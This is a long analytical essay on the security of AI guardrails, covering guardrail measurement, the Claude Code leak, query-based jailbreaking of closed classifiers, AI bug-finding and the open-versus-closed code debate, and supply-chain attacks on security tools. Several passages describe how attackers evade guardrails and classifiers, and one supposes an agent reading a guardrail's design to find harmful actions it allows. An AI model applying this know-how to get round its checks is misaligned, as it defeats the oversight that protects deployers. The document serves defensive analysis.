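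### How much of the protection comes from the guardrail?

A language model refuses many harmful requests by itself. To judge what an attacker gains by evading a guardrail, a deployer therefore needs to know how many harmful requests the guardrail blocks that the model would not refuse. Most tests don't measure this because they count the model's refusals and the guardrail's blocks together.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two. When the guardrail they tested blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request, so they could count the blocks exactly. They sent 100 harmful requests at a time to two open-weight models, and the guardrail's share of the refusals depended on what it was able to read:

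- When the guardrail read the attack as the attacker had sent it, it blocked 28 to 30 requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44. The guardrail's share was 41% to 45%.
- When the request reached the model through a channel that the guardrail doesn't inspect, it blocked nothing. Every refusal came from the model.
- When the testers gave the guardrail the original request behind a disguised attack, it blocked 98 and its share was 99%. No real deployer has that information.

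All three settings would have the same description in a table of results. In another comparison, two protected systems looked similarly safe, with one refusing 100 times out of 100 and the other 91. The first system's guardrail produced 99 of its refusals, while the second's produced none. One defence appeared to cut successful attacks by 63 percentage points, but when the testers gave it only what an attacker would send, the benefit fell to 3 points, which could have been chance.

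A company that overestimates its guardrail may also misjudge the risk of publishing it. If the guardrail blocks 30 requests in 100, an attacker who evades it completely won't necessarily succeed with all 30, because the model might refuse many of them anyway. If the guardrail never receives a certain kind of input, an attacker could learn this without the source code, from a manual that tells customers what the tool inspects, which they need to know.

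Zhang and colleagues traced the inflated results to a fault in published code. The original test program stored only one version of each request, so it couldn't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the attacker wanted. Four other public test programs had the same fault. If the developers had kept those programs private, other teams might have gone on trusting the results. The experiments used harmful requests to chat models rather than agents with tools, so the exact shares may not apply to a payments agent. Anyone testing one could still count the blocks separately in the same way.

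### The Claude Code leak

Secrecy doesn't guarantee safety either. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that outsiders have defeated closed classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI using only the ability to submit requests and see whether they were blocked. A 2026 accident at Anthropic gave some idea of what happens when a closed tool suddenly becomes readable.

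On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, which Nolan (2026) put at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. A routine update had included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the code. TechSpot reported that copies appeared on GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

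Anthropic withdrew the update promptly, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic couldn't make the design secret again, which is the situation Kerckhoffs wanted armies to prepare for. The leak did not include credentials, which Anthropic could have replaced. InfoQ (2026) noted that this was reportedly the third such exposure, so Anthropic had not reliably kept the code private.

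InfoQ also reported a concern about the system prompts, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model. An attacker who has read them no longer has to guess how to word an injected instruction to fit them. The concern is reasonable, but it describes a possible attack, not a reported one.

According to a page by pete-builds (2026) that tracked the leak, on 2 or 3 April the security company Adversa AI reported a critical vulnerability that could cause Claude Code to skip its safety checks. The page is a weak source and gives no date for a fix, so it doesn't establish how quickly Anthropic responded. If the account is right, outside readers found the flaw only two or three days after the leak, when Anthropic's own staff had missed it or not yet fixed it.

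That fits both the hope that honest readers will find flaws and the fear that attackers will. Publicity may explain the speed as much as the code does, because thousands of people started examining Claude Code at the same time. The leak made the code easier to read, but customers already had a scrambled version on their computers, which a patient specialist could have studied. The comparison is therefore between hard-to-read and easy-to-read code, with one reported flaw and no similar program that stayed closed.

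The clearest harm came from criminals who exploited people's curiosity about the leaked code. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours they had set up fake copies of it that installed password-stealing software. Some Claude Code users were also at risk because, on the same day, an attacker published malicious versions of axios, a software component that Claude Code uses. InfoQ describes that attack as unrelated to the leak.

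A leak is also worse for defenders than a planned release. The Anthropic leak gave attackers most of what an open-source release would have, but gave defenders much less. pete-builds says Anthropic sent more than 8,000 copyright requests to have copies removed. Honest researchers may have avoided the code for legal reasons, while attackers had no reason to. Nobody outside Anthropic could contribute fixes to the official version.

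### What secrecy buys

UK AISI spent months developing its method for attacking closed classifiers. A researcher at a leading company then needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The final run against Anthropic's classifier cost only about $330 but took 660,000 queries, and the one against OpenAI's took 800,000. An attacker with a copy of the weights could run that many queries on private hardware, and the company would have no record of them.

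A provider that receives 660,000 queries has many chances to notice an attack. If it flagged only one in ten and closed an account after 100 flags, the attacker would collect 66,000 flags and lose 660 accounts. The OpenAI tests ran on accounts that were exempt from bans, and UK AISI expects that ordinary accounts would probably have been closed. The institute advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because checking each request separately won't reveal that someone is practising an attack.

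Closed classifiers have also withstood human attackers for long periods. In more than 3,700 hours of attempts against Anthropic's earlier system, only one attack succeeded completely. For a newer version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports over 1,700 hours in which no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Anthropic has published papers on how these systems work but not their weights. Nobody has tested open copies of the same classifiers, so it's unclear how much of this resistance comes from secrecy and how much from good training.

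The delay from secrecy can end suddenly. The earlier system survived thousands of hours of human effort, then failed against an automated method that cost a few hundred dollars to run. A company gets something lasting from secrecy if it uses the time to improve its classifier or add other protections, but not if it assumes nobody will ever work out the design.

Secrecy can protect a self-hosted proxy more than it protects a public chatbot. A stranger who wants to defraud the manufacturer can't send test requests to its CrabTrap judge. They have to send an invoice and wait to see whether the money arrives. If it doesn't, they may not learn whether the judge, a static rule or an accountant stopped the payment. Each attempt also leaves an entry in the manufacturer's log. But an attacker who knows the model and can guess the policy can test invoices on their own copy of CrabTrap and send only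 the one that worked best, which gives the manufacturer one chance to catch the fraud instead of hundreds.

A company gets this warning only if someone checks the log for repeated failures. Without those checks, it gets only the delay. It also has to keep the relevant details private, but employees may mention the model in a job advertisement or paste the policy into a public bug report.

Keeping a guardrail's design secret also hurts honest users. Outsiders have usually seen only unexplained refusals from closed guardrails, as Mozilla.ai points out in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, while open ones allow independent testing. Mozilla.ai's own work included 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish-Sorani and Pashto, and native speakers scored the results. Few companies would think of running such a test on their own guardrail. When the design is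 closed, outsiders can still find a false block, but they can't tell whether a pattern, a classifier or a sentence in the policy caused it.

The agent that a public guardrail restrains could itself read the guardrail's design. An agent with web access could find the tool's repository, and the underlying model may have learned about the tool in training. If the agent is following an outsider's instructions, it could use that knowledge to look for a harmful action that the guardrail allows. The reasons that Claude Code's auto mode gives for its blocks could help it in the same way. The manufacturer could stop its agent from visiting the repository, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. It is safer to assume that the agent knows the design and to rely on a sandbox for the worst cases, because a sandbox limits the agent whether or not it has read the code.

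## Does AI that finds bugs favour open or closed code?

AI models can now search a whole program for flaws at a price that most companies, and many criminals, can afford. This gives open-source projects a kind of review they never had, because volunteers seldom read dull code carefully. But attackers can run the same search. In 2026, the scheduling company Cal.com and England's health service, NHS England, withdrew code from public view for this reason. The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour open or closed code. How quickly people fix flaws and install the fixes seems to matter more.

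### What Mythos Preview found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it gave only to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe about a month of tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone.

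A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. The flaw was missing from the studies in which OpenBSD's vulnerabilities seemed to be running out, because nobody knew about it. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that people have tested heavily for years, that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

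The team also tried Mythos Preview on roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, and graded each failure from level 1, a simple crash, to level 5, complete control of the program. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, reached level 3 once but no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. Serious flaws had evidently remained in public code despite years of fuzzing.

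These reports were much better than the "AI slop" that had worn out curl's maintainers. Security professionals reviewed 198 of them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Most of the findings were memory errors, which a separate program can confirm automatically. Logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, are harder to confirm because they don't crash the program. Carlini and colleagues say the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does, but they had no automatic check for these findings. Many bugs in a guardrail would be logic errors, such as a proxy that keeps running normally but fails to inspect one type of request.

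Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders can't yet check most of its claims. It withheld the details of more than 99% of the findings because nobody had fixed them. For some, it published digital fingerprints of its reports so readers can later confirm it had those reports in April.

Mythos Preview also found flaws in closed browsers and operating systems. It reconstructed plausible source code from the version that customers receive, then searched that code for flaws. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many it found or how much finding them cost, so their results can't show how much easier the search is with the original source. The method also requires a copy of the program, so closing the source hides more when a company runs its software only on its own servers.

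### How long before anyone can download such a model?

Anthropic can restrict access to its own models, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long defenders have before an open-weight model matches the best closed models.

The institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its intrusion, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the simulation as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten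 months, so the gap had narrowed. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15.

Other tests give different gaps. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put GLM-5.2's general ability at the level of a model from December 2025. An open-weight model may catch up sooner at finding flaws than at carrying out a long attack. The simulated network in the longer test had no defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-defended company would be.

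If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. An open-weight model at the level of Opus 4.6 may therefore help attackers find flaws long before open-weight models can exploit them unaided.

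### Why Cal.com closed its code

Cal.com, which makes software for booking appointments, had been open source for five years when it closed its production code in April 2026. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder Pumfleet argues that exploiting a program used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI model scan open code systematically. He compares open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". He adds that competing AI scanners each report different flaws, so the company couldn't tell when its code was safe. Because Cal.com holds its customers' booking data, it decided not to take the risk.

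His strongest point is that scanners produce different results. If each scanner finds different flaws, the company can fix everything its own scanner reports and still miss a flaw that an attacker's scanner would find. That also makes outside reviewers with other scanners more useful, but only if they report flaws before an attacker uses them.

The most quoted number in the debate is the claim that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit than closed-source ones". Cal.com attributed it to Huzaifa Ahmad, the chief executive of Hex Security, according to a ZDNet article that Slashdot excerpted. The excerpt has no data to support the figure, and Pumfleet's post doesn't mention it. The figure is one executive's opinion until someone tests it by attacking the same programs with and without the source and comparing the time or cost.

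Even an accurate figure wouldn't settle the question. In Ross Anderson's model, whatever makes work harder for attackers also makes it harder for outside testers. With a factor of five to ten, publishing the code improves security only if outsiders do more than four to nine times as much testing as the company's own engineers. A popular project might now get that much testing from people running AI scanners, but a small project that nobody scans would not.

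Pumfleet's main example is weaker still. He writes that AI found a 27-year-old flaw in "the BSD kernel" and generated working exploits within hours. He seems to combine the OpenBSD flaw, which crashes a machine, with a different flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, for which Mythos Preview wrote a working attack. In the OpenBSD case, open source worked as it is supposed to, because the people who ran the scan reported the flaw and the developers fixed it.

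It's FOSS's *Cal.com Goes Close Source Because "AI Can Easily Exploit Open Source Software"* objects that Pumfleet treats AI only as a tool for attackers, although a leading Linux maintainer appears to be using it to find and fix kernel bugs. The article also questions whether AI was the reason for the change or a convenient excuse. Cal.com still publishes a version called Cal.diy, but it lacks the features for teams and organisations, and its documentation directs commercial users to the paid product, so closing the code may have helped the business whether or not it improved security.

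Cal.com had also rewritten its login and data-handling systems, so the public code already differed from the code it ran. Attackers who had scanned the public code would have learned less about the running service than Pumfleet's argument implies. But attackers probably have no copies of the rewritten parts, so keeping those private may hide them quite well.

### NHS England's private repositories

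NHS England had published code for years under a rule that publicly funded software should be open. On 29 April 2026, it sent its teams new internal guidance requiring repositories to become private by 11 May, according to a report by the technologist Terence Eden relayed by the Linux news site Linuxiac. Teams could keep a repository public only if they showed an exceptional need and got approval from an engineering board. The stated reason was that advanced AI models could analyse public code, configurations and design choices on a large scale, and the guidance reportedly named Mythos.

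Willison (2026), in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*, also gives a more specific cause, writing that NHS England closed its code in response to vulnerabilities it had learned of through Project Glasswing. If so, outsiders had reviewed public code and reported its flaws, which is the benefit that supporters of openness promise, and the closure made further reports of this kind less likely.

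The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for open code, objected within days. Its *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) points out that attackers can still study the running services and the components they use, that withdrawing code doesn't remove existing copies, and that independent experts lose the chance to inspect the code. The point about copies is decisive for the old code, because researchers had already archived it, but it matters less for code that NHS England writes from now on. The first objection shows that attackers have other methods, but studying a running service is slower than reading its source, so the source is still useful to them.

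Linuxiac found that the main public collection of repositories consisted mostly of web page designs, manuals, prototypes and training material. Closing those repositories protects very little, but it stops other public bodies from reusing them.

NHS England had presented the change as temporary, but on 23 November *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported no sign of a reversal. At least 152 repositories from four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the start of September, and about a third of the organisations' repositories had disappeared since May. The missing repositories included code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics. Näder works for the FSFE, and the count may include repositories that teams deleted or moved for ordinary reasons. The count still suggests that the private-by-default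 rule was more than a brief pause.

Neither Cal.com nor NHS England publishes guardrails for AI agents. Their decisions were about ordinary software, so they are relevant to the parts of a guardrail that decrypt traffic, store logs and manage access. They are weak evidence about whether publishing a judge's prompt or a list of patterns helps someone evade the guardrail.

### The government's reply

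On 14 May, the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for public-sector software, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* with the science ministry. It tells departments to keep code open by default. A team that wants to close some of its code must describe the attacker, what publication would add, and how harm could realistically follow. Managers must review the exception periodically.

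GDS concedes that reading the source can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and that AI may increase this advantage. But it argues that attackers depend mainly on weaknesses that exist whether or not the code is public, and on owners who fix them slowly. It says teams should have a named owner for each repository, an address for vulnerability reports, automatic checks for leaked passwords, and deadlines for repairs. If a team can't maintain a system, GDS wants it repaired or retired rather than hidden by closing its code.

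This advice is sensible, but GDS supports it with user research and doesn't measure how much source code helps an attacker. The word "modestly" is a judgement, as is "five to ten times". GDS also assumes that public repositories leave out details that would make an attack much easier, such as "security controls or thresholds". These are minor omissions for most government software, but a guardrail consists largely of security controls, so a department could follow this guidance and still keep much of a guardrail private.

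In *Open by Default After AI*, a guest post for the Open Source Security Foundation, Kimmich and John (2026) call the guidance a direct rebuttal of NHS England. They note that NHS England had published no threat model and has considerable independence from central digital policy. NHS England kept withdrawing repositories for months after GDS published the guidance.

They consider the short lag of open-weight models their strongest argument against closing code. They say that a closure justified by one restricted model will be out of date within a release cycle, because comparable models will soon be free to download. This treats UK AISI's measurement as a forecast. The argument also supports closing code at least as well, since public code is more useful to an attacker who can download a scanner. The better reason to doubt that closure will last is that hidden code still has flaws, and models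 are getting better at finding them without the source.

### When owners run the scanners

A common reply to Cal.com and NHS England is that owners can scan their own code before attackers do. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a UK government trial of this, in which teams from nine public organisations spent a month using AI models to search the government's public repositories. They produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The fees exclude the cost of staff time to check the results, and teams already knew about and had contained some of the weaknesses. One critical weakness could have let outsiders run their own code on machines that helped to build an important government service. Departments fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

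The models needed a lot of human help. One team had several AI agents check one another's conclusions in turn, and a person then checked every result. Another used conventional scanners to give the model leads to investigate. The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how teams organised the work. UK AISI similarly found that methods involving more human effort gave more useful results when it used AI to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. An attacker needs some of this skill too, but can stop after finding one usable flaw, while the owner has to check all the findings.

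Closed code has the advantage if the owner does all the defensive scanning. Cal.com can scan its private code as thoroughly as it scanned the public version, while an attacker now has to search without the source. Owners' access to scanners is therefore not by itself an argument for open source.

Openness helps when somebody else scans the code or pays for the scan. Anthropic gave the launch partners of Project Glasswing and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview, partly to scan open-source systems, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and wider access to the successor model, Mythos 5. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found a smaller advantage. Teams had already reviewed public code before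 releasing it, so they could send it to AI companies with little extra checking. But donors will probably favour software that millions of people depend on, and the developers of a new agent guardrail with a few dozen deployers may have to pay for their own scans.

### Eighteen months in public

In November 2026, findings from the security company ControlPlane gave some support to NHS England's position. Kobie (2026) reports in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* that ControlPlane researcher Chris Nesbitt-Smith used two of Anthropic's commercial models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 public bodies. About two-thirds contained problems such as vulnerabilities or leaked credentials. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a working Microsoft credential in public for 18 months. The credential gave access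 to all its SharePoint sites, where staff share documents.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the public to notice mistakes. Well-meaning readers could see the credential for a year and a half, and it still worked when ControlPlane tested it. Finding it didn't require a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. The first phase of the owners' scanning exercise had covered nine organisations, so it left out at least 24 of ControlPlane's 33 bodies.

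Leaked credentials are also an exception to GDS's claim that publishing code doesn't create weaknesses. A coding flaw exists whether or not outsiders can read the code, but only people with access to a private repository can use a password stored there, until someone publishes it. GDS's rules forbid storing credentials in any repository, public or private, and require automatic checks for them, so the Planning Inspectorate hadn't met the minimum standard for publishing. NHS England could reasonably reply that a policy of openness has to work with existing teams, including careless ones.

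ControlPlane's figures don't compare open code with closed code. Private government repositories may contain just as many flaws and even more passwords, because their authors don't expect strangers to read the code. Two-thirds of the codebases had at least one problem, but some of those problems may have been minor.

Publishing a secret does much less damage when the owner acts quickly. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2025-07-23* (2025), an engineer accidentally published a file containing several credentials. Someone noticed 33 minutes later, and the ministry finished its repairs within 21 hours of the mistake. The Planning Inspectorate's credential was exposed for more than 600 times as long. Slow repairs seem to be common. The scanning company GitGuardian counted about 29 million credentials on public GitHub in 2025 and says removal isn't keeping up with new leaks,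 according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI surge drives record secrets sprawl across GitHub* (2026). GitGuardian sells a product for this problem, but the two government cases show the same range of response times.

### From discovery to an installed fix

AI shortens the search for a flaw much more than it shortens the repair. The table follows one flaw through six situations, counting days from its release. The numbers are made up to show how the delays interact. In this example, repair normally takes 60 days, including the time users need to install the fix. AI makes a search ten times faster, and closing the code makes an attacker's search five times slower, which is the lower end of Ahmad's claim.

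| Situation | Attacker finds it | Owner learns of it | Users have the fix | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, nobody uses AI | 300 | 200 | 260 | 0 |
| Open, both sides use AI | 30 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Open, both use AI, repair takes 6 days | 30 | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| Closed, both use AI | 150 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Closed, only the attacker uses AI | 150 | 200 | 260 | 110 |
| Open, only the attacker uses AI | 30 | 200 | 260 | 230 |

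When both sides start using AI, the open program becomes less safe even though the owner still learns of the flaw first. The 60-day repair time hardly mattered when an attacker needed 300 days. Cutting the repair time to six days solves the problem, and so does closing the code if the owner keeps scanning. An owner who closes the code and stops scanning is exposed for 110 days, which is better than leaving the code open and unscanned but worse than leaving it open while an outsider scans it and reports the flaw on day 20.

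The benefit of closing the code depends heavily on how much it slows the attacker. If AI gets better at finding flaws without the source and the factor falls from five to two, the attacker finds the flaw on day 60 and the closed program is exposed for 20 days. If attackers copied the code before the owner withdrew it, the factor is one and closing the code has no benefit.

Real repairs have several slow steps. When Anthropic described its results in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. This figure isn't a fair measure of maintainers' speed, because Anthropic had been testing for only about a month and had human experts check the most serious reports before sending them. The experts had reviewed 198 reports, while the model had found thousands of potential vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Much of the backlog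 was therefore waiting for Anthropic's reviewers, whose checks were meant to protect maintainers from a flood of reports like the one curl received.

Donations have gone mainly to work that AI already makes easy. Alongside the $100 million in credits, Anthropic initially gave $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. Projects can use the credits to find flaws and write fixes, but someone who understands the program still has to review and release each fix.

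Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study the change to learn what was wrong and attack users who haven't installed it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws reported in 2024 and 2025. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One attack took half a day and cost less than $1,000. An attacker might previously have needed weeks to build an attack, but now a user who waits a month to install a fix may be exposed for most of that month. Closing the source wouldn't fully prevent this for software that customers install, since an attacker can compare the old version with the new one.

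Deployers of a self-hosted guardrail control the last of these delays. If the manufacturer's engineer checks for CrabTrap updates once a month, she adds about two weeks on average, however quickly Brex publishes a fix. Automatic updates, which TruffleHog uses by default, can cut that to hours, but the deployer then has to trust every version the maintainer releases.

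## Can a shared security tool become a way in?

If an attacker takes over a maintainer's release process, deployers with automatic updates may install the attacker's version within hours. In 2026, attackers did this to at least two open-source tools that companies had installed to make their software safer.

Security tools are attractive targets because of what they can reach. CrabTrap decrypts an agent's web requests, so anyone who controls it can read the credentials inside them. A code scanner often runs on a company's build servers, which may also hold the passwords for publishing the company's own software. People also tend to trust security tools. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, had been letting its projects use automation from any "verified creator" on GitHub. According to the foundation's *Trivy Security Incident*, Apache switched off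 that whole category after one of those creators, a security company, lost control of its releases.

An honest mistake in a tool's code can also let an attacker in. If many companies rely on the same tool, one mistake can affect all of them at once.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities and leaked secrets. Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, describes an attack on the project in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and stole a powerful access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, explains that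 the attackers could have used a token that still worked to steal the new credentials.

On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, Trivy 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons that install and run Trivy in GitHub's automation service. Developers usually refer to an add-on by a version label, and anyone with enough access can move a label to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on one add-on and all seven on the other, so even a company that hadn't changed its version for years could be running their code. That code collected passwords and keys, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

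The Trivy team says it identified and contained the attack about three hours after it began, but the advisory lists exposure times of about three hours for the scanner, four for one add-on and twelve for the other. On 22 March, the attackers used another stolen credential to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. Those were available for about ten hours. The attackers may also have interfered with the public discussion. StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for build systems, saw at least 17 bot accounts post generic praise within one second in a GitHub thread about the incident.

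LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects applications and agents to many companies' language models. Its developers scanned its code with Trivy, a security tool meant to find leaked credentials. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe the attack began with the compromised scanner. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy.

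The two accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible because, at LiteLLM's normal installation rate of about 1,700 a minute, 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version. The download count doesn't show how many organisations were affected.

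PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest. Some of the people exposed hadn't chosen LiteLLM themselves; they got it by installing an agent framework or another program that depended on it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because that image fixes the version of each component.

The attackers put their code into the Trivy release while GitHub's servers were building it, and they uploaded the LiteLLM packages directly to PyPI. The main public code of both projects stayed clean, so an independent reviewer could have read all of it and found nothing wrong. The alliance's argument about outside readers is therefore little help against this kind of attack, although open source did allow a different defence. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, makes its own build of Trivy from the public code, so users of its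 official version were unaffected.

### Guardrails AI

In May 2026, an attacker compromised Guardrails AI, an open-source Python framework that checks what language models receive and produce. GitHub's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, confirms that the attacker published a malicious version on PyPI on 11 May. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project.

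The maintainers told anyone who had installed the version to treat their machine as compromised and replace every credential on it. They also cancelled all keys for two of their own services. According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub token and used it to get the secrets needed to publish a release.

According to the advisory, the maintainers saw no requests from the malicious version to their own servers and no evidence that user data had left through their systems. This is weak reassurance for a deployer who had installed that version, because malware normally sends stolen data to the attacker.

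The same group may have carried out the Trivy and Guardrails AI attacks. OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) attributes the Guardrails AI attack to a group called TeamPCP, whose name also appeared in the Trivy malware. Aqua Security considers that attribution plausible but warns that someone else could have planted the name.

### When the maintainer is the attacker

While the attackers in these cases stole credentials from honest maintainers, whoever was behind the xz backdoor of 2024 became a maintainer. Linux systems use xz to compress data, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work on it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish releases.

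The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given its owner control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found it because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first malicious release and before most stable Linux systems had adopted it.

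Freund began investigating because a slow login caught his attention, and a more efficient backdoor might have lasted much longer. His discovery is often cited as a success for open source, and he did need access to the code to work out what was happening. But part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the release files and missing from the public repository, so anyone reading only the repository would have seen just part of it.

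Attackers could use the same approach on new agent tools. One person reportedly does most of the work on Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and a tired maintainer has good reason to welcome help from a capable stranger. A project could require a second maintainer to approve each release, but only if it has two who can read the code properly.

### Delays, pins and signatures

PyPI recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores packages newer than a set age, such as three days. It also recommends pinning, in which the deployer names the exact version to install and the installer checks it against a fingerprint calculated from its contents. The table gives estimates of how each would have worked for deployers who had a clean version before the attack.

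| Malicious release | Exposed for | Three-day cooldown | Exact pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours | Effective | Effective |
| Trivy add-on | About 12 hours | Ineffective, because old labels changed | Effective in most cases |
| LiteLLM | 2½ hours | Effective | Effective |
| Guardrails AI | About 2 hours until discovery | Effective | Effective |
| xz | 34 days | Ineffective | Effective until the next upgrade |

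Pinning has to cover whatever the tool loads. Some companies had pinned the Trivy add-on to code from before 9 April 2025, which loaded the other add-on by its label. According to GitHub, those companies would have received a clean copy of the Trivy add-on but a malicious copy of the other one.

Both measures also delay genuine fixes. If Brex fixes a serious miss in CrabTrap, a three-day cooldown leaves deployers exposed for three more days. PyPI therefore suggests combining cooldowns with a scanner that flags urgent fixes, and two popular update tools already skip the wait for security updates. Cooldowns may also work less well if everyone uses them, because fewer users would come across a bad release early and report it, as concerned users did in 13 reports to PyPI about LiteLLM. Researchers who scan every new release would still check for problems during the wait.

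A digital signature helps to show who made a release, but how well it protects deployers depends on how the attacker got in. The LiteLLM attackers bypassed the project's normal release process, so a deployer who required proof that packages came through that process could have rejected theirs. The Trivy attackers triggered the project's own process, so Trivy now instructs users to check when a version was signed as well as whether the signature is valid. A signature would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was entitled to sign releases.

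Maintainers can also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen credential. LiteLLM's scanner needed to read the code, but it didn't need to run where it could expose a publishing token. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived tokens with ones that expire almost immediately. LiteLLM has adopted this method and, since the attack, has rebuilt its release process with isolated environments. The manufacturer could likewise give its payments agent a bank credential that works only for approved suppliers. An attacker who controlled the proxy could then read the credential but couldn't use it to pay themselves.

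Closed products face the same risk. In 2020, attackers put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-management product from SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. A stranger can't become a volunteer maintainer of a closed product, but can apply for a job at the company or bribe someone who works there. Homebrew built Trivy from source, which customers can't do with a closed product.

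Aqua Security's commercial platform, which includes a version of Trivy, was apparently unaffected. Aqua says it builds the platform on separate systems and adds changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. This explanation is credible, though the company has an obvious interest in reassuring its customers. A deployer with enough staff could copy the arrangement. The protection comes from the separation and the delay rather than from keeping the code secret.

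### Flaws in Anthropic's sandbox

A tool can fail without any attack on its maintainer. Anthropic publishes the sandbox that Claude Code uses as an open-source library, sandbox-runtime. GitHub's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025) reports that the library didn't enforce its network limits in one configuration. Users who had asked for no network access at all were among those affected, and their agents could connect to anything.

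An outside user reported the flaw. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix to 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox became generally available. The advisory followed eight days later and rated the flaw low severity, which seems too low for a sandbox that wasn't limiting the network. The advisory doesn't give the date of the user's report, so readers can't tell how quickly Anthropic acted on it.

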